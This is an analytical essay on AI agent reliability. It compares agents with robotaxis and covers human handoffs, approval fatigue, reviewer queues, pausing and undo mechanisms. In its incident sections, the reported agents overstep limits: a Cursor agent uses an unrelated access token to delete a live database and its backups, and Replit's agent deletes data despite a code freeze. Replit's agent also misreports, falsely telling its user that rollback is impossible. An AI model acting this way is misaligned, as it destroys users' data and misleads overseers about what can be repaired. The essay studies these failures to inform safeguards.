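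Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. This increase is hard to judge without knowing how often the agent makes errors on each kind of task. If it makes five times as many errors on the most complex tasks but asks only twice as many questions, it asks fewer questions per error on those tasks.

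In Anthropic's wider sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though this too is probably an overestimate. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People are therefore most often present for work such as editing a single line of code, where a handoff takes the least effort and there are the fewest mistakes to catch.

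When an agent's work consists of files on a computer, stopping does little harm, because a half-finished program stays as it is until the user answers. To that extent, the claim that agents can easily hand tasks over to a human is right. But it leaves out the errors an agent never asks about, and the effort and attention a person needs to answer the questions it does ask.

### Errors that lead to no question

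An agent asks for help only when something in the task signals a problem. The agent that paid the supplier's invoice twice had no reason to stop, because the invoice came back under a new number and matched its purchase order. The share of errors that handoffs catch is the share the agent flags, multiplied by the share of flagged errors that the person recognises. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and flags 50 of them, and a reviewer recognises 90% of those, or 45 errors. A perfect reviewer would catch 50, but if the agent flagged 80 errors, the original reviewer would catch 72. Making it easier for the agent to ask doesn't help with errors it never notices, which are caught only if somebody happens to be watching and interrupts.

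The person who gets a question has to rebuild the context. Krafcik's remark about lost awareness applies to an office too, although an office worker usually has minutes to respond and a driver has seconds. To decide whether an agent should pay a disputed invoice, a manager may have to read the contract, the correspondence and a record of the agent's actions. The longer the agent has worked alone, the more there is to read. The agent can write a summary, but if it has misread the contract, the summary will probably contain the same mistake. The blog post's warning about wrong information fits this case well, although it was too strong for a car with a dirty camera.

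One person can also do only so much of this reading well. In a comment below a post, DSHR's Blog quotes the writer Dan Davies, who asks how many words of ordinary business English a manager can check for accuracy in a day before their mind wanders. Davies expects companies to overestimate the number, because every manager will want to pass for an exceptional supervisor. Companies may also take a long time to find out, because people may not notice their judgement failing as quickly as they would notice their legs giving way.

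### Approval as a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The 97% figure alone does not prove that frequent prompts make users careless, because most of the actions were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved those too. Users may have rejected plans more often because a plan describes the whole job while they are still thinking about it, whereas a permission prompt shows a single command in the middle of other work.

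To separate careless approval from justified approval, Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

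Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The setting may also have lowered the result, because the testers were not protecting their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the decline within a session is consistent with approval fatigue. In the formula, a c of 13.6% adds less than a tenth of a nine, while the invented c of 80% in the earlier example added seven-tenths. A company that counts "a human approves every action" as a strong safeguard could be wrong by about six-tenths of a nine.

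In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, David Gomes and Travis McPeak describe how the coding tool Cursor uses a small model to judge risky actions before they run. When the model blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user. About 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some business customers who had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, but the comparison is loose because one figure counts chats and the other counts actions.

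Prompting users less often should let them give each prompt more attention. But it also makes them more like the car owner who has to take over less than once a year and by then has lost track of what the car is doing. Krikorian's attention lapsed while he was supervising a system that almost never needed him, and the same happened to the testers when they were prompted constantly. Developers have to find a rate of prompts between these extremes, and none of these studies shows what it is.

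### One reviewer and many agents

Even if people answer every question carefully, there may be too many questions for them to answer. Suppose a reviewer needs 6 minutes on average for each request, and each agent asks once every 4 hours. The reviewer can handle 10 requests an hour. Thirty agents send 7.5 an hour, so the reviewer is busy 75% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But requests arrive unevenly, and some take much longer than others, so a queue forms. If arrivals are random and the time per request varies randomly too (in the way that mathematicians call exponential), the standard formula for a single queue is:

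average time to an answer = s / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time the reviewer spends on a request, and ρ is the share of the reviewer's working time spent on requests. The result includes the wait and the 6 minutes of review.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 25% | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 30 | 7.5 | 75% | 24 minutes |
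| 36 | 9 | 90% | 60 minutes |
| 40 | 10 | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 30 agents to 36 increases the reviewer's work by a fifth, but the average answer takes two and a half times as long. At 40 agents the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the backlog keeps growing.

The formula assumes that agents keep sending requests at the same rate however long earlier ones wait, as they might if each agent started another task after asking. If each agent instead does nothing until it gets its answer, the queue can't grow without limit, because waiting agents send no new requests. With 40 such agents, the average time to an answer is about 32 minutes. With 60, each agent waits about two hours for every four hours of work, so the company gets about as much work as 40 agents would do without waiting.

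Running another copy of an agent costs little, as Patel points out, but each copy sends its questions to the same reviewers, and companies cannot copy reviewers. The blog's author makes a similar calculation for Tesla. He takes 1.1 million Full Self-Driving customers, guesses that they use it 5% as intensively as Waymo uses its cars, and assumes that Tesla's software would ask for help no more often than Waymo's. Tesla would then need almost 2,000 remote operators on duty.

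Larger teams answer faster at the same workload. Two reviewers who share one queue from 60 agents are also busy 75% of the time, but the average time to an answer falls from 24 minutes to about 14, because one can take the next request while the other is stuck on a long one. With 70 people sharing a queue, waits should be negligible on an ordinary day unless nearly all of them are busy. These calculations assume that requests are independent, which was not the case in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

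A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city that day, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before they proceed. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and that the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later told the city's supervisors that the cars had managed the early stages without many problems. By evening, more of them were asking for checks and overloading the system.

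The telephone line for emergency services also jammed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that a 911 dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called the line 31 times in all.

Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from Waymo itself. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January the company gave the state regulator no count of stalled cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, so some cars may have been unable to reach an assistant. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, raised that possibility soon after the event. It also raised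 the possibilities that the cars rejected every suggestion the assistants made, or that Waymo managed its queue badly. Smith has seen companies in the industry without adequate systems for sorting and reassigning excess requests, and he warned that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answered would have mattered. Waymo's later account fits the queue explanation best. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

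Software agents can run into the same trouble. If a change to an accounting system's login page stops 30 agents at once, a reviewer who needs six minutes for each has three hours of work, and the average answer arrives after about 93 minutes. Copies of the same model are also likely to stop at the same unfamiliar input. A company that measured its queue in an ordinary week would not anticipate these delays.

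After the blackout, Waymo set out to reduce its cars' requests for human confirmation, a check it had introduced as a precaution when the service was small. It began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible if the cars are usually right about dark signals, but the software then has to get those crossings right without human confirmation.

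A company short of reviewers may be tempted to have them work faster instead of adding more. If the reviewer of 36 agents spends 3 minutes on each request that needs 6, the average time to an answer drops from an hour to about five and a half minutes, and the agents do more work. But the shorter wait doesn't reflect the errors that the reviewer misses by hurrying.

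## Pausing, and how fast damage is done

A request can wait for a reviewer only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Agents seem to have more time than cars in this sense, because most office work has no deadline and pausing does no harm. But agents work far faster than people can read, so an agent that doesn't pause can do lasting damage within seconds, before a person can step in.

### The Cruise crash

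The software driving a moving car cannot put off a decision, because the car carries on as before until the software acts. At 18.4 miles an hour the car covers 27 feet every second, so the software has to reassess the road many times a second.

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. By Exponent's reconstruction, the woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Most human drivers need up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and 2 to 3 seconds if it is unexpected and the road is dark. She was 21.5 feet from the car, which would have travelled about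 40 feet in 1.5 seconds.

The software was also too slow. It sent its first steering and braking commands a quarter of a second before the impact, and the car had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses the same investigation to argue that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent, in its summary, is more doubtful that the car could have avoided her. A rough calculation supports Koopman if the brakes worked almost at once. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have had to brake at about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which is hard but possible on a dry road.

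The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again. Its software had classified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that it still had to move. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Slipping wheels then triggered a second stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that stop, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

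Before the impact, events in the street determined how quickly the car had to act. Afterwards the car had stopped, and nothing in the street required it to decide within a twentieth of a second whether to move. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes of interviews that Cruise held later that month, one of them had seen the woman on the bonnet. Koopman thinks a brief wait for these staff would have been justified, even if it held up traffic. They might still have given a wrong answer, as the assistant in the Austin school-bus case did. But Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

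Stopping can also do harm, so engineers design cars to pull over. A stationary robotaxi may block an ambulance or a fire engine, and the California DMV now requires companies to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area when emergency officials ask. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have influenced Cruise's design. He also points out that a "minimal risk condition", despite its name, need not carry the lowest possible risk. To choose between staying and moving, a car needs to know where the people around it are, and the Cruise car had lost track of the person it had just hit.

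### What waiting allows

Most software can stop without first finding a safe place. If an agent pauses for an hour, an email or a payment goes out an hour late, usually with little harm. A second person or another model can use that hour to check what the agent proposes. The tool can also do a trial run that lists every change it would make without making any. Or the system can hold an instruction for a set time, during which anyone can cancel it.

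PocketOS, an American company that makes booking and payment software for rental companies, had none of these safeguards on 24 April 2026. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with access to its live systems at the cloud provider Railway. The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that it took to be part of a test copy. The volume held the live database and its backups, and a single call erased them in nine seconds. Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

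Nobody needed that volume deleted that day. A trial run could have shown that the live database would be deleted, and an hour's delay would have given someone time to cancel. Once the data was gone, however, restoring it was urgent, because some rental companies could not find records for customers who were arriving to pick up their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

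Most of this comes from a public post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to blame Railway as well as the agent. Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed instead of checking, but an explanation a model writes afterwards on request is weak evidence of what went wrong. The accounts differ on what the agent had been told to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misinterpreted an instruction to clean up unused resources, while the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

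Delays add up if they apply to every action. An agent that takes 50 actions in a row, with a ten-minute hold on each, waits more than eight hours. If only two of those actions delete or send anything, holding just those two cuts the wait to 20 minutes. A trial run takes less time, but it shows only what the tool itself will do, not, for example, how a supplier will respond to an email. Its results also go out of date if someone changes the data before the real run.

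### Markets, live calls and half-finished work

A delay is useful only if someone acts on the warning it provides. Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had almost an hour and a half of warning before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August 2012. From 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails identifying an error in its order-routing software. Staff did not generally read these messages, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

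*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the findings of the SEC, the American securities regulator, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying them. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight routing servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which was meant to send out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the function again. The new code reused the old function's on-switch, so when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, they turned on the old function, and it kept sending out trades without stopping at the customers' totals.

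In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. That loss brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

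Markets are an exception to the rule that software can wait, because prices keep moving. After the orders stopped, Knight still had billions of dollars of positions whose value changed by the minute. But stopping the router at any point would have kept those positions from growing. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but they could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from, and the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The final total was more than 3,000 times the limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second, too soon for anyone to react.

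An agent on a live telephone call can pause for only a few seconds. A caller who asks whether an insurance policy covers a trip abroad won't stay on the line while a reviewer spends six minutes reading the policy. The agent can offer to call back, which gives the reviewer time unless the caller is about to travel. A company that judges its agents by how many calls they complete may discourage them from making that offer.

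Pausing is harder when an agent is repairing a running service, because the service stays broken while the agent waits. Some engineers want agents to respond to outages first and call a person only when the agents get stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but he worries that an agent will make an outage worse by trying to fix it. People would then arrive late and have to make sense of both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while it is still making more. This is a forecast, but the Cruise car made a similar mistake when it responded to a collision by moving before anyone had looked.

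An agent can also do harm by stopping halfway through a task. Suppose it is moving 400 customers from monthly to yearly billing by cancelling each old plan and creating a new one. Stopping it leaves at most one customer without a plan if it handles them one at a time, but could leave all 400 without one if it cancels every old plan first. Databases can avoid this by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do, but they usually can't do this across the systems of several companies. An agent that has told the bank to pay an invoice and then stops before recording the payment in the accounts may pay it again when it restarts. Developers therefore have to plan where an agent can safely stop, as engineers do for cars.

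### Damage at machine speed

It took nine seconds to erase PocketOS's data. Someone reading 240 words a minute would get through 36 words in that time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which Claude Code deleted about 466 files a second. By the time a person has read the first few lines of such an agent's log and decided to stop it, the agent may have already deleted everything.

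Slowing an agent down helps in some of these cases. At a limit of 100 deletions a minute, deleting 48,000 files would take eight hours, long enough for someone to notice. A rate limit would not have saved PocketOS, because the agent erased everything in a single call, but a delay before that call took effect might have. Knight was the opposite case, because each order was small and the damage came from the number of orders.

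Damage also happens sooner when many agents work at once. Suppose one task in a million goes badly wrong, and a company runs 1,000 agents that each do 50 tasks a day. Together they do 50,000 tasks a day, so a bad failure happens every 20 days on average. A clerk with the same failure rate, doing 50 tasks a day for 250 days a year, would have one about every 80 years.

Patel's figure for a human driver is one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about seven years. That implies about 57,000 miles a year, far more than most people drive. At 13,000 miles a year, the distance would take about 30 years. His figure and the one-in-a-million rate are illustrations, not measured rates, but they show how much volume matters. The company would need a failure rate of about one in 128 million tasks, or two more nines of reliability, for its 1,000 agents together to fail badly only once in seven years.

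A company with 1,000 equally reliable clerks would also meet a bad case about every 20 working days, because this exposure comes from the number of tasks, not from a fault peculiar to machines. But 1,000 agents are much easier to start than 1,000 clerks are to hire, and copies of one model are more likely to fail together. One bad case every 20 days is the same average rate as 100 bad cases on a single day every 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If such clusters occur at random, a company has about a 70% chance of seeing none in its first two years, and may conclude that its agents are safer than they are.

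When agents fail together, the damage depends on how soon someone stops them all. A thousand agents that together do 50,000 tasks a day complete about 35 a minute. If a change to a shared system spoils one task in ten, and nobody stops the agents for 45 minutes, as at Knight, they spoil about 156 tasks, compared with about 17 if someone stops them after five minutes.

Stopping every copy after one failure is disruptive, and companies may resist it. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before the October crash without injuring a pedestrian. Its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event, and the company kept its other cars on the road in California until the state suspended its permits 22 days later. Koopman thinks it should have stopped the fleet at once. If a failure is an isolated one-in-a-million case, stopping 1,000 agents gains little, because the next failure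 is probably weeks away. But the next may be seconds away if all the copies share the cause. People usually can't tell which case it is from a single failure, and a short pause to find out is much less disruptive for agents doing office work than for cars carrying passengers.

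## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent prevents further damage but doesn't undo what it has already done. How much of the damage lasts depends on u, the share of uncaught errors that someone can undo. Agents' errors look much easier to undo than those of cars, because agents work mostly in files and databases that can keep old copies. But u also depends on what the agent did, how the company set up its systems, and how soon people notice the error.

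### Reversible, repairable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore exactly what was there before. If an agent's edit breaks a program, a programmer can go back to the previous version. An action is repairable if a second action can make up for it, even though traces remain. When an agent charges a customer twice, a refund returns the money, but both charges stay on the statement and the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. An action is irreversible if neither is possible, as when an agent sends a client's file to the wrong person, the example in the first section, or deletes the only copy of a file.

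Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent overwrites a customer's address and a log keeps the old one, a clerk can put the old address back, but that will not return a parcel that has already gone to the wrong house.

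The same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab that contains a half-written form. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran in somewhat different test set-ups, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who lists "close tab" as a safe action would be wrong for some forms.

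Whether an action gets repaired also depends on whether someone has a duty to repair it. The software vendor TinyFish gives the example of American credit cards in its newsletter. When a customer disputes a qualifying billing error, they don't have to pay the disputed amount during the investigation, and the card issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. But if a purchasing agent orders the wrong item while acting within its authority, the charge may not count as a billing error, in which case the buyer has to rely on the seller's goodwill.

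### How undo works and what it leaves out

Programmers mostly use version history to undo an agent's edits. A system such as Git saves a snapshot of a project's files each time someone commits a change. A programmer can return to an earlier snapshot or add a new one that cancels only the agent's edit. Neither method recovers uncommitted work or reverses what the faulty program did while running, such as sending emails. The programmer also has to undo the right commit. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague committed work after the agent did, so going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

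A database transaction is a group of changes that stays provisional until the program commits it. If anything fails before then, the database discards the whole group. After the commit, cancelling has no effect. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed every update before reporting back to the agent, so by the time the agent could have spotted a mistake, it had no open transaction to cancel.

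An agent can work on a staging copy instead of the live system, and a person or an automatic check then decides whether to transfer the result. Coding agents often work this way, on a separate branch of the project that a programmer reviews before merging. Deleting the copy undoes everything the agent did in it, but not changes that have already been transferred. The copy must also be separate from the live system, because an agent may mistake live data for test data, as happened at PocketOS.

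With delayed deletion, the system hides a deleted item and erases it only after a set period, perhaps 30 days. Until then, anyone with access can restore it. This doesn't help when an agent overwrites a record, unless the system also keeps the old contents. Backups cover both cases because they are complete copies made at intervals and kept elsewhere, but they restore the data only as it was when the last copy was made. If a company backs up its database at midnight and an agent corrupts it at five in the afternoon, restoring the backup loses 17 hours of everyone's work.

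None of these mechanisms can undo changes in another company's systems. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later step of the task fails, restoring the local files leaves the server running and the bill growing. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) concludes that its undo system would have to know how to reverse every outside action it allows. In this example, that means asking the cloud provider to shut the server down, which engineers call a compensating action. They can pair each step of a job with its compensation and, if the fourth step fails, run the compensations for the third, second and first in that order. Compensations can fail too. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work about 86% of the time.

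Restoring the agent itself to a checkpoint from before it paid an invoice can cause a double payment, just as stopping it halfway can, because it has no record of having paid. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several papers from 2026 found that restoring a checkpoint can repeat outside actions unless the system separately records which ones have already taken effect.

### How often agents do something irreversible

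In its study of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls. A small share per call can become a large share per task. If every call had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of n calls contained at least one would be:

1 − 0.992ⁿ

For a task of 50 calls this is 33%, and for a task of 200 calls it is 80%.

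In real tasks, irreversible actions cluster. An agent that sends meeting reminders may send dozens in one task, while an agent repairing a program may send nothing. At Anthropic's rate of about 0.8% of calls, a thousand tasks of 50 calls each would include about 400 irreversible calls. If no task had more than one, 40% of tasks would contain an irreversible action. If the 400 calls were concentrated in as few tasks as possible, only 8 tasks, or 0.8%, would contain one.

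The kind of work probably matters most. About half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of those calls and 1.5% of the rest were irreversible, which averages to 0.8%. A 50-call programming task would then have a 5% chance of including an irreversible action, and a 50-call task of another kind would have a 53% chance. A company whose agents write to customers could therefore underestimate its risk by relying on the average.

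The estimate is uncertain. Claude rated each call alone, without seeing the customer's wider systems, so it had little way to tell whether a file being deleted had a backup. Some of the calls may have been simulations, such as security tests. The sample also gives extra weight to jobs that make many calls, including programming work in which the agent edits the same files repeatedly.

Even a perfectly accurate 0.8% would not mean that u is 99.2%, because many tool calls only read something and leave nothing to undo. If nine calls in ten only read, the irreversible ones would make up 8% of the calls that change anything. Waghmare and Sufi looked at tools rather than calls. They gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use, marking 333 as changing nothing and 115 of the other 203 (57%) as irreversible.

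That figure counts the tools on offer, whether agents use them often or never, and it rates each tool by the broadest thing it can do. The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others put the tool in a class that was harder to undo. Neither study measured the share of errors that are irreversible, which the formula requires. An irreversible action is not necessarily an error, since most emails to customers are what the company wanted to send.

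### Two deletions with opposite outcomes

In July 2025, the AI agent of Replit, a platform for writing and running software, deleted a user's live database during a code freeze. The user, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software industry forum SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had told it to change nothing. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025).

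The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Other accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin did so manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post that relays Fast Company's interview with Replit's chief executive, credits the company. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes and warned that it discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint.

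The code freeze failed because it was an instruction to the model, and the agent could still reach the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune, the company then began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. The rollback had worked, but Lemkin nearly did not use it because he believed the agent's claim that the deletion could not be undone. A model's statement about whether its mistake is reversible is no more reliable than its other statements, and people are likely to ask about this just after it has made a serious error.

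PocketOS had the opposite experience nine months later, because its cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume that the agent deleted. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Gizmochina reports that the token allowed far more than PocketOS had intended, and that the newest usable backup was about three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

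PocketOS may have recovered most of its data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but also that a full reconstruction would take weeks. The article gets the day of the deletion wrong, so its other details may also be wrong. If it is right about Cooper, Railway could recover data that its customer could not recover alone. That would fail Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, and a company cannot rely on a chief executive stepping in.

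Backups failed in a similar way at DataTalks.Club, a site run by Alexey Grigorev. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in its register of AI incidents, says that Claude Code was helping to move the site to a new server when it ran commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The commands deleted the live systems, the backups and two and a half years of data. A backup that the agent can delete still protects against hardware failure but gives little protection against the agent.

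### What experiments on undo have measured

Researchers long proposed undo systems for agents without testing how well the systems recovered. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents' memory and state, and none that measured recovery. Several groups have measured it since.

Saving an agent's old states can add little to its running time. The system in *Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace after every tool call, which added about 1% to the running time on one set of tasks and less than 3% on another, compared with 20% and 59% for full snapshots. In *Cordon* (2026), the median rollback took about four milliseconds. But these systems restore only what they have saved. *DeltaBox* (2026) warns that undoing file edits can leave running programs out of step with the files, because the programs still hold the newer state in memory.

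Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested whether agents complete more work when they can return to an earlier point in a task. Their system lets an agent choose a checkpoint, restores its files and conversation to that point, and adds a note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62% of the time without the system and 88% with it. The researchers also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each from the same point with and without rewinding. Agents finished 30% of these runs when they could rewind and 8% when they could only carry on.

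Returning to an earlier state can work better than repairing a mistake. In one task, an agent had to fix a software library, catalogue a set of image files, and leave six deliberately broken files unchanged. The agent that could not rewind catalogued the files with a wrong setting that overwrote the broken ones. It made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals, and the run failed. The agent that could rewind made the same mistake, but it went back to just before the cataloguing and kept its finished repairs to the library.

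When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the agent's conversation and left its files changed, the agent succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 62% for agents that never rolled back. The agent then had no record of changes that were still in its files. The full system restores files in the agent's workspace but nothing outside it, so it could not have undone a sent email or a payment.

When an agent uses another company's system, it may not know whether there is anything to undo. For example, a payment service may charge a card and then lose its connection before confirming. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated office tasks in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. Two small open models completed 84% of the tasks when the confirmation arrived. When it was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the tasks they could complete. With the simplest method, where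 the software around the model sends the request again, 53% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. Two newer commercial models recovered only 21% and 22% of the time with this method.

These low figures reflect the resending rule, which the researchers fixed in advance, at least as much as the models' judgement. When every service recognised a repeated request by its label and ignored it, recovery with the commercial models rose to 97%, with no duplicates. Changes that stopped halfway were much harder to recover from. On four such tasks, neither resending nor labels recovered a single case. Checking the state of the service before trying again recovered 26%, all on one task.

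Agents rarely return to an earlier state unless told to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They pushed an agent off course in a task it had previously completed, and let it continue. To test whether it had restored the earlier state, they replayed the remaining steps of the successful run and checked the result, which also catches hidden changes that a screenshot would miss. The best open model recovered less than 1% of the time on average. Telling agents to return to a specific earlier state raised recovery by about 18 percentage points on average.

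The gain in finished tasks was much smaller. With a recovery step, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while the best open model's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per setting, either change could be due to chance. Bang and colleagues did find a plausible way for recovery to do harm, which is that an agent that restores the wrong state may carry on as if it were the right one.

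### Noticing an error in time

An agent or a person has to detect a mistake before either can undo it. After each attempt by Zhuang and colleagues' agents, a checking program reported which requirement they had failed. An agent that pays the wrong supplier usually gets no such feedback.

The time people take to notice an error affects u. Suppose a company keeps deleted records for 7 days and people notice wrong deletions after 3 days on average. If the delays vary randomly in the same way as the review times in the queue calculation, people notice about 90% of the errors while they can still undo them. If the average delay is 10 days, they notice only about half in time. The lasting failure rate in the first section's worked example would then rise from 0.2% to 1%, even with the same agent and undo system. With that 10-day delay, keeping records for 30 days would raise the share of errors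 that people can undo to 95%.

A longer undo period does not help once other work depends on the error. If an agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier on Monday, a clerk can correct them that day in a few seconds. By Friday the company may have sent a dozen payments to that account, and correcting the details will not recover them. Someone has to ask the bank or the account holder to return each one.

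Undoing an agent's action late can also destroy good work. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file to its earlier version erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. Another method compared the current file with its versions from before and after the agent's edit, and removed only the agent's change. If both had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. Replit's rollback, which discards everything after the checkpoint, did little harm in Lemkin's case because he used it soon after the deletion. A month later, he would have had to choose between recovering the deleted records and keeping a month of new ones.

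Drivers and cars correct small errors all the time. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can steer back, and one that misses a turning can take the next and lose a few minutes. These corrections repair the error but don't undo it, because the car cannot put itself and everyone else on the road back where they were a moment earlier. Many driving errors need no repair because nobody was near enough to be affected. After a collision, the car can only avoid making things worse, which the Cruise car in San Francisco failed to do.

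If an update makes self-driving cars drive worse, the company that runs them can reinstall the previous version on the whole fleet, much as a programmer goes back to an earlier commit. But this affects only future trips. Waymo's software recall could not undo the times its cars had already driven past stopped school buses.

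## How large the worst losses can be

An error that nobody catches or undoes may waste a clerk's afternoon or ruin a company, and either counts as one failure in the lasting failure rate. People who expect agents to need fewer nines of reliability than cars usually assume that most of an agent's lasting errors do little harm, because software seldom kills anyone. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who had advised the American road-safety agency NHTSA, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that "while a language model may give you nonsense ...".

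Her sentence compares the usual failure of a language model with the worst failure of a car. But most car crashes are mild too, and a software error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. A fair comparison needs the usual and the worst failures of both kinds of system, and a rough estimate of how much of the total harm the worst ones cause.

### Ordinary and fatal crashes

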